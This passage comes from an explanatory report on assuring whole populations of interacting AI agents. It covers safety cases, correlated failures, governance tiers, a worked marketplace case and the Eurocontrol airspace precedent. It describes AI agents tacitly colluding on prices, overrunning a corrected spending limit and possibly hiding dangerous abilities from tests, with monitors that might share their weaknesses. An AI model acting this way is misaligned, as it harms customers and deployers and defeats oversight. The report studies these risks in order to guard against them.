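# Proposals for assuring whole populations of interacting AI agents, beyond safety cases for single models

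## What a safety case covers, and why failures between agents fall outside it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions towards a goal, with limited human direction. Companies deploy agents to write code, answer customers, process insurance claims and buy supplies. The organisation that puts an agent to use is its deployer, and it has often bought the underlying model from someone else. As agents spread, more of them interact with other organisations' agents, and some of the harm they can cause results from these interactions.

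Assurance means giving people good grounds to believe that a system is safe. Most AI assurance assesses one system at a time. Ecosystem-level assurance would assess an agent population, meaning all the agents, from any developer or deployer, that can affect one another in a given sector or network. It would use argument and evidence to justify confidence that this population stays within acceptable risk. The main proposals are safety cases that cover a sector or that a regulator holds, common standards for communication between agents, verifiable identities for agents, tracing and monitoring, and stress tests modeled on those in financial regulation. All of them try to cover something that a single system's safety case leaves out.

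### The safety case for one system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The method was developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had traditionally assured safety by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not lead companies to examine the safety of their own systems thoroughly. Under a safety case, a system is considered unsafe until the company argues convincingly that it is safe.

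Two papers applied safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) presented a procedure and a collection of arguments for making them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, October 2024) explained how companies and regulators could use them.

Buhl and colleagues break a safety case into four parts and sketch each one for a hypothetical model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective defines "safe enough", which in the sketch means that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The argument connects that objective to claims a reviewer can check, here the claim that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence consists of test results, reports from outside testers who attacked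 the model, and expert advice on which abilities would be dangerous. The scope lists the conditions under which the argument holds: who has access to the model, which safeguards are running, and how much the model may improve before the developer must write a new case.

Test results alone do not make a safety case. Even if a developer runs the best tests available, it must also explain why passing them means that the risk is acceptable.

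The developer usually writes the safety case before a major decision such as a release. A reviewer inside or outside the company checks the reasoning, and the case then goes to whoever makes the decision, such as a board of directors or a regulator. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. Clymer and colleagues propose adding a "risk case", in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. They argue that developers leave important threats out of safety cases and that reviewers may not notice the gaps.

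It is uncertain how well safety cases work, even in industries where they are established. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that they are effective, although practitioners mostly believe they are, and critics in older industries have complained of false assurance. A more basic difficulty for agent populations is that a safety case applies to an individual system. Buhl and colleagues contrast it with a safety framework, which is a company's policy for all of its frontier models. A framework covers more systems, but only those of one company.

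### What counts as the system

An individual system can still be enormous. Clymer and colleagues use the word *macrosystem* for the whole collection of models, ordinary software and people that a developer proposes to deploy. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the protocols for narrowing the deployment if something goes wrong. The *deployment setting* is everything the macrosystem interacts with, including users, online services and physical infrastructure.

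Their procedure has six steps. The developer describes the macrosystem and its setting, then names the outcomes that must not happen, such as the theft of the model's parameters from the server. Next it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that companies with permission to adapt the model will keep to the terms of service. It then divides the macrosystem into *subsystems*. A typical subsystem is a single agent plus the classifier that monitors its outputs. The developer argues that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself. Finally, it looks for ways several subsystems could cause one together, and argues that these are unlikely too.

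Safety cases do address interaction in their sixth step, and a developer that runs a thousand cooperating agents would have to think hard about it. But that step covers only what the developer has put inside the macrosystem.

When one developer supplies a buying agent and another supplies a selling agent, each treats the other's agent as part of the deployment setting in its own safety case. Each developer can state assumptions about the other's agent, for example that it reports truthfully what it has agreed to. But neither can inspect or test that agent, and neither will necessarily hear when the other replaces its model. Both developers therefore cover what happens between the two agents with an assumption, and neither has to analyse it.

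The paper's definitions cover more than its procedure does. Clymer and colleagues hold that a macrosystem causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of its AI systems. A disaster that two companies' agents produced jointly would meet that definition for both companies, so each would be answerable for an event it had no means of studying beforehand.

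Both papers also focus on catastrophes, which Clymer and colleagues illustrate with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Much of the harm researchers expect from interactions between agents is smaller and more frequent, such as wasted money, exhausted resources and higher prices. The method allows a lower threshold, and Buhl and colleagues note that safety cases could address other risks, but a regulator would have to ask for safety cases that cover ordinary commercial harm.

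### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

An interaction failure is harm that arises from how agents affect one another and that testing each agent alone would not reveal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents that share a goal fail to work together. *Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate where cooperation would be desirable. *Collusion* occurs when agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, where people need them to compete.

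The best worked examples are in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, prepared for the Australian government in August 2026. In one, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on, in plain English, to a second agent that makes bookings. The message is accurate but omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes its usual case, an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Both agents serve the same person, and the fault lies in the handover between them. A form with compulsory fields would have exposed the gaps. Such faults are common. A study by Cemri and colleagues, which the report cites, traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent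 systems to miscoordination.

In their simplest case of conflict, several agents with separate tasks share one daily quota of calls to an online service. Each agent does its own task best by calling the service whenever that helps, so together they use up the quota long before it resets. Every task then stalls, including those of the agents that called sparingly. The same logic applies to water in a reservoir or capacity on a power line, and language models have run down shared resources in much this way in simulated fisheries and pastures. One organisation does little good by configuring its agents to hold back, because this leaves more for agents that do not.

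Reid and colleagues illustrate collusion with an invented online marketplace where several large sellers each run a pricing agent told to maximise profit. The marketplace prohibits price-fixing, and no seller asks for it. Each agent adjusts its prices many times and observes the others. Rivals match price cuts, which lowers everyone's margins, but they often follow price rises too. Prices settle well above the competitive level without the agents exchanging any messages, and customers pay the difference. A similar pattern has occurred with simpler software. Assad and colleagues, whom the report cites, studied German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms and found that margins rose by roughly 36% where two or three stations competed. Deployers gain from this kind of failure, so they have little reason to look for it.

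Hammond and colleagues complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although these systems will soon interact with one another. Their argument that better single agents will not be enough is strongest for conflict. It hardly needs an experiment there, because two agents that each serve their owner faithfully will still clash if their owners' interests do. They also warn that a group of agents might acquire a dangerous ability that none of its members has. That would weaken a safety case based on the claim that a model, examined alone, is too weak to do serious harm.

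Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) go further in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*. They argue that even perfectly aligning every model, so that each behaves exactly as intended, cannot prevent collective failure once feedback between models dominates. The paper is conceptual and leaves testing to later work, so this claim is best read as a hypothesis.

Assuring each system separately does prevent some failures between agents, because many begin as one agent's mistake that the others pass along. In a study cited by Reid and colleagues, Barrak examined a chain of three agents that planned, executed and criticised a task. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents repaired only a small fraction of earlier errors, so a more reliable planner would have helped a good deal. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its own summary of *Risks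 and controls for multi-agent systems*, acknowledges that none of the failures is entirely new, but says that agents change their speed and scale and leave people fewer chances to intervene. Single-system assurance therefore remains necessary, though it largely cannot address conflict and collusion.

### A hundred agents that each pass the test

Part of the problem is arithmetic. Suppose one event, such as a sudden price drop, reaches a hundred agents at once, and each agent mishandles 1% of such events. A tester who tests any one of them on enough such events will record a failure rate of 1%. If the pass mark allows 1%, all hundred agents pass.

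How many fail at once depends on something that the test did not measure. If the failures are independent, the number of agents that fail on a given event follows a binomial distribution with a mean of one. On about 37% of events no agent fails, and on another 37% exactly one does. The probability that ten or more fail together is

P(X ≥ 10) = Σ (from k = 10 to 100) C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k) ≈ 0.000000076,

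or about one in thirteen million. Now suppose that all hundred agents run the same model and fail on the same events. On 99% of events nothing goes wrong. On the remaining 1%, all hundred fail together. This is correlated failure, many agents failing at the same time for the same reason.

In a mixed case, ten different models each drive ten of the agents, and failures are completely correlated within a model and independent between models. At least ten agents then fail whenever any model does, which happens on 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, of events.

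| Arrangement | Average number of failures | Chance that ten or more fail | Chance that all hundred fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 1 | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 10^200 |
| Ten models, ten agents each | 1 | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 |
| One model | 1 | 1% | 1% |

Moving from one model to ten practically eliminates the risk that all the agents fail at once, but it makes a failure of ten agents almost ten times as frequent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many simultaneous failures the sector can absorb, which no test of a single agent can measure.

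Suppose individual tests measure perfectly that each of a hundred agents fails on 1% of events. The average number of failures per event is then one, but the chance that ten or more agents fail together could still be anything from zero to 10%. It would be zero if exactly one agent failed on every event. It cannot exceed 10%, because a larger chance would by itself push the average above one.

Real populations lie between the rows of the table. Agents that share a model may have different instructions, tools and data, so they will not all fail on the same events. Agents with different models are not independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This counts heavily against assuming independence, but it does not give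 the rate at which models err together, which the table would need. A deployer also usually cannot find out which models the agents on the other side use unless an agreement obliges their owners to disclose it.

The table also leaves out how agents react to one another. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that compare a few insurers or energy retailers on behalf of many consumers. When one seller trims its price, the agents all switch to it. That seller responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest, which then raises its price too. Each agent has done what its user wanted, and testing any one of them would reveal no failure.

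### Who can act at each tier

The obvious remedy is to test and supervise the agents together. Whether anyone can do this depends on who controls them, and Reid and colleagues build their report on that point. They distinguish three tiers of governance by the minimum set of rules shared by any two agents that interact. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. In *open environments*, agents interact without a central authority.

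In one of their examples, a company gives a purchasing agent a $20,000 limit for server hardware, and the agent negotiates with a supplier's agent for several days. Partway through, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. Because the purchasing agent checked its authority only once, at the start, it closes the deal above the new limit.

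If the selling agent had belonged to another division of the same company, this would have been a case of singular governance and a minor nuisance. The manager could have cancelled the order, read both agents' logs, and tested the two together in a sealed environment before letting them trade again. Singular governance corresponds to what Clymer and colleagues call the macrosystem, and their sixth step can be applied to it. That step is still hard, because individually safe agents may fail in combination, and the failures can take many rounds of exchange to appear.

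Reid and colleagues set the story in an online marketplace, which is federated. The manager now controls only the buying agent. The supplier may already have shipped the goods or committed its own subcontractors, and in practice the only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. The most helpful controls would have been a cooling-off period before deals become final or a rule that both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format, but the marketplace would have to introduce them. It would also have to run any joint test of buyers' and sellers' agents, because no participant can see enough of the others' agents to build a faithful copy. The company can ask for these measures or trade elsewhere, but it cannot impose them. In a safety case, the marketplace's rules would support the developer's assumptions about the other side.

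Those assumptions have no such support on the open internet. The company may be unable to find out who runs the selling agent, or whether several apparent sellers are the same one. Nobody has the authority to issue identities to every agent, demand records or order a shutdown across the whole network. According to Reid and colleagues, the deployer has two options. It can restrict its agent's tools and tasks until the agent can do little harm, which also makes the agent much less useful. Or it can have the agent deal with others that follow the same voluntary standards, over shared infrastructure that Reid and colleagues consider largely immature.

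A deployer can change tier without deciding to. A help desk built for human customers comes under singular governance only while its customers are human. Once a customer sends their own agent, the system includes an agent the company does not control, and the company may never learn of it.

It is unclear how much agent activity already takes place beyond the singular tier. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian firms and other industry representatives in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another by design. Public-facing agents mostly follow tight scripts. Parts of their account of open environments are explicitly about what could happen. Agent payments are further along. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some bank customers authorise an agent to complete purchases. Both the merchant and the bank can recognise that an agent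 made the transaction.

### Judging whether a proposal is feasible

The proposals for assuring agent populations range from technical standards to legal powers. We can compare them by asking whether the technique exists, whether anyone has the authority to apply it, whether anyone can obtain the data it needs, and whether it still works when some of the agents do not cooperate.

A proposal can meet one requirement and fail another. For instance, the cryptographic standards for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues such credentials across organisations. The technique for joint testing is unfinished. The number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and researchers have so far kept to simplified simulations. Authority is most lacking when a failure spreads through infrastructure that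 many companies share. No single operator could halt it, and one that tried might lack legal protection for the interruption.

Data on AI incidents is scarce because public databases mostly record harm after it has become news, while companies discover many failures internally and have reputational reasons not to disclose them. When an incident involves two companies' agents, each company holds only part of the record.

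The question about cooperation is the hardest to answer. A voluntary scheme covers only those who join it, and the parties with the most to hide have the least reason to join. Even if testing is compulsory, no finite set of tests can prove that an agent lacks a dangerous ability if its owner or its own training gives it reason to conceal what it can do, although one demonstration is enough to prove that it has the ability.

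## How a safety case for a whole population of agents could be argued

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a full safety case for a population of agents run by several organisations. Most of the parts exist separately, including methods for splitting a large safety argument among suppliers, techniques for testing groups of agents, and designs for safer agent markets. The outline below illustrates how they might fit together, using a fictional marketplace and made-up figures.

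### A claim about one marketplace

Suppose that 120 hospitals and 80 suppliers trade gloves, syringes and drip sets on one online marketplace. Each hospital and supplier has its own agent, and the 200 agents complete about 6,000 negotiations a day. Five software firms built the agents on three language models. One company, the operator, runs the marketplace, sets its rules and can suspend trading.

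The top claim has to be precise enough for evidence to refute it. Here the operator claims that, under its rules, the agents' trading causes at most about two seriously failed orders a year, and that the yearly chance of a market-wide failure is below 1%. An order fails seriously if it leaves a hospital without an essential item or commits the hospital to spending far more than it authorised. A market-wide failure occurs when ten or more hospitals run short of the same item, or overpay for it, at the same time.

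Someone must decide whether these risks are acceptable, and the organisations that bear them may not be the ones that gain. High prices, for example, benefit suppliers at the expense of hospitals. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) addresses such trade-offs in an ethical argument that sits above the technical ones. This argument includes the claims that benefits and remaining risks are shared fairly among everyone affected, and that no group bears risk without any benefit.

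The case also needs to define which agents belong to the population. A workable rule is to include any agent that can place, change or accept an order, directly or by instructing another agent. A courier's scheduling agent is therefore outside the population until a supplier lets it change delivery quantities. The case relies on assumptions about everything outside the population, for instance that banks settle payments within a day.

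According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), traditional safety cases rely on clear boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, which modern AI systems lack. The marketplace's operator can control who registers but cannot isolate the marketplace from outside offers, because a hospital's agent that finds a cheaper one elsewhere will use that price in its next negotiation.

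### Four branches and their evidence

The top claim divides into four branches.

| Branch | What the operator must argue | Evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent behaviour | Each agent stays within its owner's limits and handles ordinary orders correctly | Test results, tool permissions, the safety case for the underlying model | Software firms and model developers |
| Interaction failures | Fewer than one in a million negotiations between working agents ends in a seriously failed order | Joint tests, simulations, trading records | The operator, though each owner has the internal records of its own agent |
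| Correlated failures | No shared fault misdirects enough agents to cause a market-wide failure | A list of the models, tools and data that agents share, and tests that give many agents the same input | Software firms and model developers, unless the rules oblige them to disclose it |
| Detection and recovery | The operator notices a failure and contains it before it reaches ten hospitals | Results of drills, hospitals' stock levels, the share of bad orders that suppliers can still cancel | The operator, hospitals and suppliers |

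To argue the branch on interaction failures, the operator would list the ways two working agents can fail together, name the control for each, and explain why the evidence shows that the control works.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give a starting list of risks in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute report. The list includes errors that spread from agent to agent, messages that lose information, wrong assumptions about what another agent knows, agents that reinforce one another's mistakes, goals that conflict even under one owner, and correlated failure among agents with similar models, which they call "monoculture collapse". Because the science of these systems is weak, they advise organisations to combine several kinds of evidence, such as simulations, records of use and adversarial testing, and to increase the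 agents' exposure in stages.

The 2025 report assumes that one organisation controls every agent, and it excludes open markets. It also leaves each organisation to judge how severe failures are. The marketplace operator would have to add collusion and deliberate deception to the list and run the tests on agents whose inner workings it cannot see.

Detection and recovery may be the least developed branch. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and identifies recovery as a key challenge. Suspending a faulty agent does not undo what other agents did in response to its messages. If a hospital's agent orders ten times too many gloves, the supplier's agent may have turned other buyers away before the hospital's agent is suspended. Yang and colleagues also warn that a failure in a multi-agent setting is easily mistaken for one caused by interaction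 between agents. To assign a failure to the right branch, the operator would need records of what each agent received and did.

### Contracts between suppliers

No single party could write this whole case, because the software firms will not show their rivals how their agents work. Safety engineers handle such situations with a modular safety case, in which each supplier makes the safety argument for its own component and separate arguments cover how the components fit together. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) organises the modules around assume-guarantee contracts.

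A contract is a pair (A, G). A is a set of assumptions about a component's surroundings, and G is what the component guarantees if they hold. Two contracts in the marketplace might be:

- **Buying agent.** Assuming that every offer is complete and stays open for an hour, and that the hospital's current spending limit is available, the agent never accepts an offer above that limit.
- **Selling agent.** Assuming that buyers confirm orders in the marketplace's standard form, the agent makes only complete offers, keeps them open for an hour and never promises more than the supplier has in stock.

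In its module, each software firm argues that its agent will meet its guarantee if its assumptions hold. Another module covers the link between the two agents, with an argument that the seller's guarantee is strong enough to satisfy the buyer's assumption. For example, an offer that stays open for two hours would satisfy it, but thirty minutes would be too short. The advantage is that the buyer's module can stay as it was when a firm replaces its selling agent. The firm must write a new module for that agent, and someone must recheck the link.

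Contracts can also be circular, with the buyer relying on the seller and the seller on the buyer. The reasoning still works if each agent keeps its guarantee at every step as long as the other has kept its own up to then, because neither can be the first to break its guarantee.

The method's assumptions fail in an open population. McGeorge and Glomsrud start from a complete map of the components and their contracts, which experts have already verified. The operator could draw such a map for 200 registered agents, but on the open internet nobody knows in advance which agents will meet, so nobody can check that one agent's guarantee matches another's assumption. A stranger's agent may also offer an untested guarantee.

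Assumptions about the population as a whole are harder to guarantee, even if every agent is registered and honest. For example, a supplier can deliver reliably only if the hospitals' agents do not all switch to it in the same hour. No buying agent can guarantee this, because each controls only its own orders, but the operator could by limiting how fast orders to one supplier may grow.

Contracts also cover only the properties someone thought to write down. Agents that sell goods could drift towards higher prices together while each kept every guarantee in its contract. McGeorge and Glomsrud rely on a separate method to make the set of contracts complete.

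Agents that run on language models will also break their contracts some of the time. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore propose contracts that hold with a stated probability. They combine these with a standard bound that does not require failures to be independent. If N agents break their contracts with probabilities q₁ to q_N, then

P(all agents keep their contracts) ≥ 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N).

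Suppose each of the 200 agents has a 99.9% chance of keeping its contract for a month. The bound then guarantees only an 80% chance that all of them do. If each has a 99.5% chance, the bound guarantees nothing. For the bound to guarantee a 99% chance for the whole marketplace, each agent would need a 99.995% chance. Bensalem and colleagues developed their three layers of checks for a single agent, and they call the extension to multi-agent settings the most important unfinished work in their field.

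Engineers have made some progress in assuring machines that combine without advance planning, such as connected cars. Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, says in its introduction *ConSerts* that it is virtually impossible to write a final safety case for such combinations during development. Its alternative is a conditional safety certificate, which lists a machine's guarantees and the conditions for each. The institute's *Overture* describes how this works in a factory. When the factory regroups its machines, software combines their certificates and checks that they are compatible. Monitors then collect evidence from each machine and guarantees from the others. If a machine's conditions hold, it can give further guarantees.

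The marketplace operator could require a similar certificate at registration and suspend any agent that stops meeting its conditions. This would work for conditions that software can check immediately, such as a valid spending limit, but not for the absence of collusion, which can be checked only by looking at prices over time.

### How many clean negotiations are enough

At 6,000 negotiations a day, or about 2.2 million a year, a failure rate of one in a million would produce the two failed orders a year that the top claim allows. To support that rate from experience, the operator would need a long run without failures. Suppose the agents complete n independent negotiations and none fails. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a run would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

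(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Bringing 3/n down to one in a million takes three million negotiations without a failure, or 500 days of trading. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million negotiations.

The total can also hide a bad pair of agents. N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 200 agents form 19,900, and 400 would form 79,800. In the marketplace, 9,600 of the pairs consist of a hospital and a supplier. If the three million negotiations are spread evenly, each of these pairs completes about 310. A pair that fails once in a thousand negotiations would then have a better than 70% chance of showing no failures. Testing every such pair to the one-in-a-million standard would take 28.8 billion negotiations, or about 13,000 years of trading. Some failures also occur only among three or more agents, and 200 agents form 1.3 million groups of three.

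The operator could reduce the work by grouping agents by model. Three models for the buyer and three for the seller give nine combinations, and running three million negotiations for each combination would take about 12 years. This approach assumes that agents on the same model behave alike, which would also make their failures likely to coincide.

Shared models weaken the basic calculation too, because negotiations are no longer independent trials. In an extreme case, negotiations come in batches of 1,000 that use the same model version on the same kind of order, and each batch succeeds or fails as a whole. Three million clean negotiations then count as only 3,000 trials, and the upper bound rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. Real trading would fall between this case and full independence. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating bounds from such data as an open problem.

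Operating experience is even less useful for assessing market-wide failures. The operator would need about 300 years without one to show, from that record alone, that the yearly probability is below 1%.

Dividing the claim into two parts makes it somewhat easier to support. If a dangerous shared fault appears in at most one year out of ten, and the operator contains at least nine in ten such faults, the yearly probability of a market-wide failure is at most 1%. About thirty successful drills would support the containment figure, if the drills resemble real faults. The figure for shared faults would still need thirty years without such a fault, so the operator would have to rely mainly on simulations and on the design of the marketplace, such as a cap on the share of trade that agents on one model may handle. The two figures also can't simply be multiplied if the operator's monitoring software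 runs on the same model as the agents, since one fault could then disable both.

### Keeping the case current

Developers may replace their models before the operator has 500 days of evidence. If they replace each model every four months, the agents complete about 720,000 negotiations in that time, and a record with no failures supports a failure rate of at most one in 240,000. That rate would still allow a failed order every 40 days. With three models on separate schedules, one is replaced roughly every six weeks, and some of the evidence goes out of date each time.

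Safety engineers have long recognised that a safety case needs updating. McGeorge and Glomsrud quote the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, which called for updates regularly and after any major change of circumstances. But *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional cases assume that the system and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage the changes. Updates also take a lot of work. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. People still do most of the review. Language models can find some faults in a case, but they sometimes invent problems or give comments too general to use.

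A case for agent systems should therefore track more than test results. *Accountable partial understanding* lists the authority people have delegated to agents, evidence AI tools have produced, changes in assumptions, remaining unknowns, and events that invalidate the argument. In the marketplace, the operator would label each piece of evidence with the model and agent versions it came from. When a version changed, software would flag every claim that rested on the old one. To learn of new versions in time, the operator would have to require notice of changes as a condition of registration.

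The safety case would also need a rule for the period before new evidence arrives. One option is to give the new version a tenth of the trade, with low limits on order size. At 600 negotiations a day, a month without failures would cover 18,000 negotiations, enough to rule out only failure rates above one in 6,000. During that month the argument would rest mostly on the low limits, which keep any single failure small. Evidence from the old version could add some support if the operator showed that the two versions behave alike on tests that predict failures in real trading, but someone would first have to establish that such tests exist.

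### The nearest published designs

Habli and colleagues come closest to a structure for the whole case. Their design allows several system safety arguments under the ethical argument, each resting on arguments about the AI models inside the system. Their example is an aviation case with separate arguments for a ground-based and an airborne system. A marketplace case could have one argument for each software firm's agents and another for the operator's platform. Habli and colleagues also ask for an argument that the system stays safe outside its intended operating conditions, which for the marketplace might mean a sudden epidemic.

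Examples from Habli and colleagues show why control over the components matters. In one, an AI system for treating sepsis recommended large, sudden changes in a drug dose in 35% of cases, while clinicians made such changes in 3%. The developers linked this hazard to the system's training, changed the training objective and input data, and reduced the figure to 8%. A marketplace operator might find an equally clear hazard, but it would have to persuade five software firms to change their agents. Habli and colleagues give no example in which separate firms run the agents, and they call for case studies of safety cases for actual AI systems.

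Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, supply controls that such a case could draw on. They work at Google DeepMind, and their main concern is that general intelligence might first appear in a network of narrower agents. They propose four layers of protection for agent markets:

- **Market design** includes gates between the market and the outside world, deposits that agents forfeit for malicious or negligent behaviour, and circuit breakers that slow or stop trading.
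- **Baseline agent safety** sets minimum standards for entry, such as resistance to attack and a reliable way to shut the agent down.
- **Monitoring and oversight** looks for dangerous patterns across the market, using trigger levels that participants do not know.
- **Regulatory mechanisms** include liability, insurance and limits on concentrated power.

The proposals address some failures that contracts miss. To detect collusion without communication, they recommend looking for correlated outcomes as well as suspicious messages. Safety checks are also expected to make agents slower and more expensive, so careful suppliers could lose business to reckless ones unless buyers can see the difference and will pay for it.

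The strength of the design depends on its four layers failing for largely unrelated reasons, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If each layer missed one dangerous event in ten, one in 10,000 would get past all four if the misses were independent, but one in ten would if the layers all missed the same events. Some overlap is likely, because the design uses AI judges and AI monitors, which could share weaknesses with the agents they check. Many of the measures also need further development. *Distributional AGI Safety* has no top claim with a threshold and no argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, so it provides a list of controls for a safety case but not the case itself.

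### What assurance specialists object to

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) question whether AI developers use safety cases properly even for single systems. They argue that work on frontier AI, including the 2024 papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, uses the term but leaves out much of the established practice. In older industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service, whereas for frontier AI it tends to be an argument, made shortly before release, that tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and successful test flights are only part of the evidence.

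This objection is stronger for a population, because its agents have no common design stage. The operator receives the 200 agents as finished products, and their owners can change them without consulting one another. The operator does design the trading rules and can keep improving them, so it could make a safety argument that covers the marketplace itself throughout its life. In an open network, nobody can make even that argument.

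Feakins and colleagues also criticise the field's focus on catastrophes, which leaves it unclear who decides which other harms count. Harms are easier to identify for a marketplace because its purpose is known. The operator can ask hospitals what happens when drip sets run out, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model has to guess at its uses. New agents may still bring new hazards, so the list of hazards would never be final.

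Another danger is "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believed. Habli and colleagues cite the review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which highlighted this problem. The danger is probably greater with many contributors, since each software firm can assume that someone else has checked the links between modules. The shortage of evidence adds to the danger, because an operator that needs three million clean negotiations and has 720,000 will be tempted to fill the gap with confident wording.

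The independent "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed might guard against this. But Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British defence ministry have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That record counts against the idea, but it comes from systems for which one organisation was responsible. An independent critic might be more useful in a marketplace, where no supplier sees the whole system.

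In established practice, a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulation expects that risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Each software firm could own the risk from its own agents. Within the marketplace, only the operator could own the risk that interactions among everyone's agents leave ten hospitals without drip sets. But the operator's income depends on the trading it might have to stop.

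## Regulators and sector bodies as holders of the safety case

The operator's conflict of interest is a reason to have a regulator or a sector body, such as an association of hospitals, hold the safety case instead. The holder maintains the whole argument, acts on it, and is accountable for it after an accident.

### Three possible holders

| Holder | What it would receive | What it would decide | What it would answer for |
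|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator that writes the case | Test results, logs and incident reports, which it could demand from every firm if the law allowed | Whether agents may trade, and under which rules | Its reasoning, before courts, parliament and public inquiries. Many regulators are largely immune from claims for damages |
| A sector body that assembles the case | Modules that members submit about their own agents | Common rules and conditions of membership | Careless assembly. Members would stay responsible for the truth of their own modules |
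| A platform operator that argues for its own marketplace | Its own trading records, and whatever it demands at registration | Who may trade, within what limits, and when to suspend trading | The safety of its rules, probably under its contracts with participants |

The last column is partly guesswork, because no legislature appears to have settled who is liable for a population-level case.

The choice of holder matters most when agents trade in several places. Suppose the 80 suppliers in the hospital example sell through three rival marketplaces. Each operator sees only the orders on its own marketplace, so all three could miss that buying agents built on the same model are emptying the same glove warehouses. A regulator could combine the records, while a sector body could do so only for marketplaces that had joined it. But a regulator that works from reports could not suspend a faulty agent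 within seconds, so the operator would still need the power to stop trading even if it did not hold the safety case.

### How Eurocontrol argued for a whole airspace

In January 2002, about 40 countries in and around Europe cut the minimum vertical distance between cruising aircraft from 2,000 feet to 1,000. The change, called reduced vertical separation minima (RVSM), applied between roughly 29,000 and 41,000 feet and created six more flight levels. No airline could show by itself that the change was safe, because each airline's risk depended on how accurately everyone else's aircraft kept their height. Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European air traffic, therefore wrote a safety case for the whole airspace.

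About 3,000 operators flew some 10,000 aircraft at these heights, according to Eurocontrol's *European Programme for Implementation of Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)* (2001). The programme divided the duties among four groups:

- Eurocontrol designed the operating concept, assessed safety across the region and built the system for measuring aircraft heights.
- Operators modified their aircraft to meet a common technical specification.
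- National authorities approved aircraft and operators for the new airspace.
- Air traffic service providers adapted their software and trained their controllers.

The safety case combined an assessment of what could go wrong, an estimate of collision risk and a safety plan from each country. Eurocontrol planned to submit the case first to its own Safety Regulation Commission. Eurocontrol's Provisional Council and a planning group of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, would then decide whether to go ahead.

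The case had to show that height-keeping errors caused by technical faults, such as a faulty altimeter, would lead to at most 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. A second target, of five per billion, covered vertical collisions from all causes, including mistakes by pilots and controllers.

Nobody could observe enough flights to check such targets directly, so Eurocontrol multiplied two quantities that it could estimate:

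collision risk per flight hour = (how often aircraft one level apart pass directly over each other) × (the probability that errors have put both at the same height).

Izquierdo (2004), in *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004*, applied this method to two years of data from the new airspace. Exact overlaps are rare, so the analysis counted aircraft that passed within half a nautical mile of each other and scaled the number down. This gave about 0.0081 overlaps per flight hour. For the second quantity, the analysis fitted curves to measured height errors and estimated how often errors would be large enough to cancel the 1,000 feet. The result was

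0.00809 × 3.62 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹

fatal accidents per flight hour from technical errors, about 85 times below the target. The figure depends heavily on the rarest, largest errors. It was almost four times smaller than the previous year's estimate, mainly because more data allowed a better estimate of those errors.

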